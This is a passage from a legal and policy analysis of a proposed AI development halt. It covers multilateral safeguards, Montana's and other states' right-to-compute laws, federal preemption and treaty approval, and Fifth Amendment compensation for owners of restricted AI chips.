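Doubters have to explain why they worry about inspectors but not about the companies. Scher and colleagues count mass surveillance and concentrated power among the dangers that a halt would reduce. This part of their case needs much weaker assumptions, because AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to help a government watch its citizens or to let a company replace most of its staff.

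The risk of authoritarianism also supports much milder measures. Scher and colleagues compare their agreement with a race that has hardly any rules, but a government could audit the largest developers and cap only the largest training runs. Belfield thinks oversight of frontier AI could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, which would restrain the few people MIRI worries about without registering a university's servers. MIRI would answer that better algorithms will eventually let smaller groups build the same systems. If so, the case for controlling small clusters depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and the risk of authoritarianism isn't enough to justify it.

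### Safeguards

Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Multilateral control makes it harder for one government to abuse the system, but each additional state with a veto makes it easier to block harmless work. The rules can address both problems by requiring several states to agree before the authority refuses or disables anything, while letting any one qualified official approve routine jobs. MIRI would probably find this too permissive for training runs.

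Under narrow authority, inspectors could check only whether a job was forbidden training. They could not pass what they learned to the police or the tax office, or refuse a customer because of the customer's politics. Belfield describes a technique that lets an auditor learn whether a chip is in use but nothing about its work. The auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared job.

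None of this gives a refused user a remedy. To provide one, the law would have to set a deadline, require written reasons and allow an appeal to someone independent of the inspectors. MIRI's earlier treaty draft came closer because it set a deadline. A right of access would go further and require operators to accept any lawful customer at published prices, as telephone companies and railways have long had to.

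The best model for guaranteeing countries access to computing may be the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for members that can't buy fuel because of a political dispute. A similar bank with 1 percent of the world's AI chips could offer computing power equal to about 200,000 H100s. But the chips would have to be in some country, and its government could cut off their power.

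The agreement also needs a way to end. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions after years of successful research on controlling AI, but they leave the exact conditions open. The governments that hold the power would decide whether those conditions had been met, and the restrictions would continue until they did. The agreement could instead have the restrictions expire every few years unless members voted to renew them, but then a country that wanted to resume development would only have to wait and vote no.

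### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect access to computing before anyone restricts it. Montana's governor signed the country's first such law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny and normally reserve it for matters such as limits on the content of speech.

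Under the act, an interest is compelling if it is of the highest order in protecting the public and less restrictive means can't achieve it. Examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centers. The act's definition of "computational resources" includes practically any tool for processing information, so it clearly covers AI chips.

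If Montana adopted MIRI's 16-chip limit, a court would surely accept preventing human extinction as a compelling interest. The state would struggle to meet the rest of the test, because MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and because owners could avoid the limit by moving their servers to another state. A rule that also covered an apartment block full of gaming cards would not be narrowly tailored.

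The act is weaker than it looks. It protects computing only for lawful purposes, so the state could argue that it doesn't cover training runs that another law forbids. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception. The legislators tried to strengthen it by finding that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression already include a right to use computers, but Montana's courts don't have to accept that finding.

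The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts legislation for states to copy, promotes a model bill, also called the *Right to Compute Act*, with much the same test. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists five such measures in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most based on ALEC's model. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

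New Hampshire came closest to a strong right to compute. A proposed constitutional amendment there would have provided that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", with no stated exceptions. Unlike Montana's statute, it would have bound later legislatures. The state House rejected it in January 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Constitutional Amendment 6*. An ordinary bill passed the House in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May instead of voting on it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). The advocacy group Cornerstone's page on the bill, *HB1124* (2026), lists 11 submissions in support and 96 against. However, people who submit testimony are rarely typical of the public, and the House committee had backed the bill 15–0.

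In February 2026, a Virginia committee postponed a right-to-compute bill to the next session, and LegiScan's *VA HB1521* (2026) lists it as dead. South Carolina's bill was in committee that spring, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*. The center, a free-market research group in Michigan, argues that these laws attract investment and make governments justify their restrictions. It reports that opponents of Ohio's bill complained about data centers' water use but did not attack its main principle.

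The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would restrain cities, counties and state agencies but exempt the legislature, so lawmakers could still impose a chip limit. A committee approved the bill in June 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* showed no further action by late July. According to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026), the legislative session was in its final weeks at the end of November, after voters had approved all 21 local measures to restrict or block data centers. If the bill passed, data center owners could use it to challenge such measures, although it treats remedying public nuisances as a compelling interest. Disputes over noise, water and electricity are more likely than a chip limit to test right-to-compute laws in the near future.

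### Whether a federal limit or treaty would prevail

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, including a state constitution. Montana's act defines government as state and local bodies only, and one section rules out any reading that would displace federal law. Congress could therefore impose a speed limit in Montana as easily as in any other state.

A treaty would also prevail, though usually only after Congress had passed a law to carry it out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a treaty binds the states directly only if it was meant to work without such a law. Two-thirds of the senators voting would first have to approve the treaty. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count, so if all 100 senators voted and every Democrat was in favour, the treaty would still need 11 Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities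 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several AI measures but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

States could still make enforcement harder. Since *Printz v. United States* (1997), the federal government can't order state officers to run a federal program, so Montana's police could decline to look for unregistered chips. MIRI's plan relies on domestic law-enforcement agencies to find small clusters, and if the state police declined, federal agents would have to do it alone. If a state agency chose to help, a chip owner might argue that the agency's policy of helping was a restriction that had to pass Montana's test.

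A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would probably block a state ban on large training runs. It would leave right-to-compute laws largely unaffected, because those laws restrain the states themselves.

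The US Constitution's protection of free speech also applies to federal laws. Courts have treated computer code as a form of expression, but a rule about where hardware may be kept doesn't depend on what anyone wants to express, so it would probably survive a free speech challenge. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are more vulnerable, particularly if they stopped people from publishing. In 1979 a federal court blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

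### Compensation for owners

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts almost always require the government to pay when it takes possession of property, but usually not when it regulates how the property is used.

If the government ordered owners to hand over their chips, it would very likely owe them the market price. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins that growers had to set aside for the government, the Supreme Court held that the duty to pay covers movable goods as well as land. The laboratory with 24 H100s could claim up to $750,000 at MIRI's 2025 price, or less if the chips had lost value, but it normally couldn't claim for the research it had to abandon.

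It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation for a ban on keeping chips, because it could order owners to destroy or sell them without acquiring anything itself. Courts considered this question after governments banned bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In 2020, a federal appeals court refused compensation for Maryland's ban, partly because owners didn't have to give the devices to the state or anyone else. In 2021, another refused it for a federal ban, reasoning that federal law had already prohibited machine guns when the owners bought the devices. The Supreme Court later struck down the federal ban for a different reason. No existing law bans possession of an H100, so only the reasoning in the Maryland case would support denying compensation to chip owners.

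MIRI's draft would do neither of these things to most owners, who would keep their chips and use them remotely, so a court would apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). It would consider how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the kind of government action involved. The Supreme Court has tolerated far greater losses than the laboratory's cost of housing its chips elsewhere. In 1915 it upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that cut the value of one owner's land from $800,000 to $60,000, though the city paid no compensation.

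Owners would have a better argument against the inspectors. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It made an exception for reasonable inspections required as a condition of a permit. Nuclear plants accept resident inspectors under their licences, but a data center that opened before the agreement would not have needed a licence. It is uncertain whether the government could impose one afterwards and so avoid paying for access.

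The largest compensation claims would come from companies that bought chips to train frontier models. At the price MIRI uses, replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $625 billion. These companies could still run existing models on their chips, and a wartime case suggests their claims would fail. In 1942 the US government closed most gold mines to free workers and equipment for other mining. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines. A company might persuade a court that its case was different if its chips were under foreign guard and it couldn't remove them without permission.

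A treaty wouldn't remove the government's duty to pay compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements can't override constitutional rights. A war might remove that duty. In 1952 the Court refused compensation to oil companies whose terminals in Manila the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The government could cite that case if it destroyed American chips to stop an enemy from seizing them.

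Congress could settle most of these questions by promising compensation in the law that set the limit. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material in the country and guaranteed just compensation to anyone who already had some. Private companies could not own such material again until 1964.
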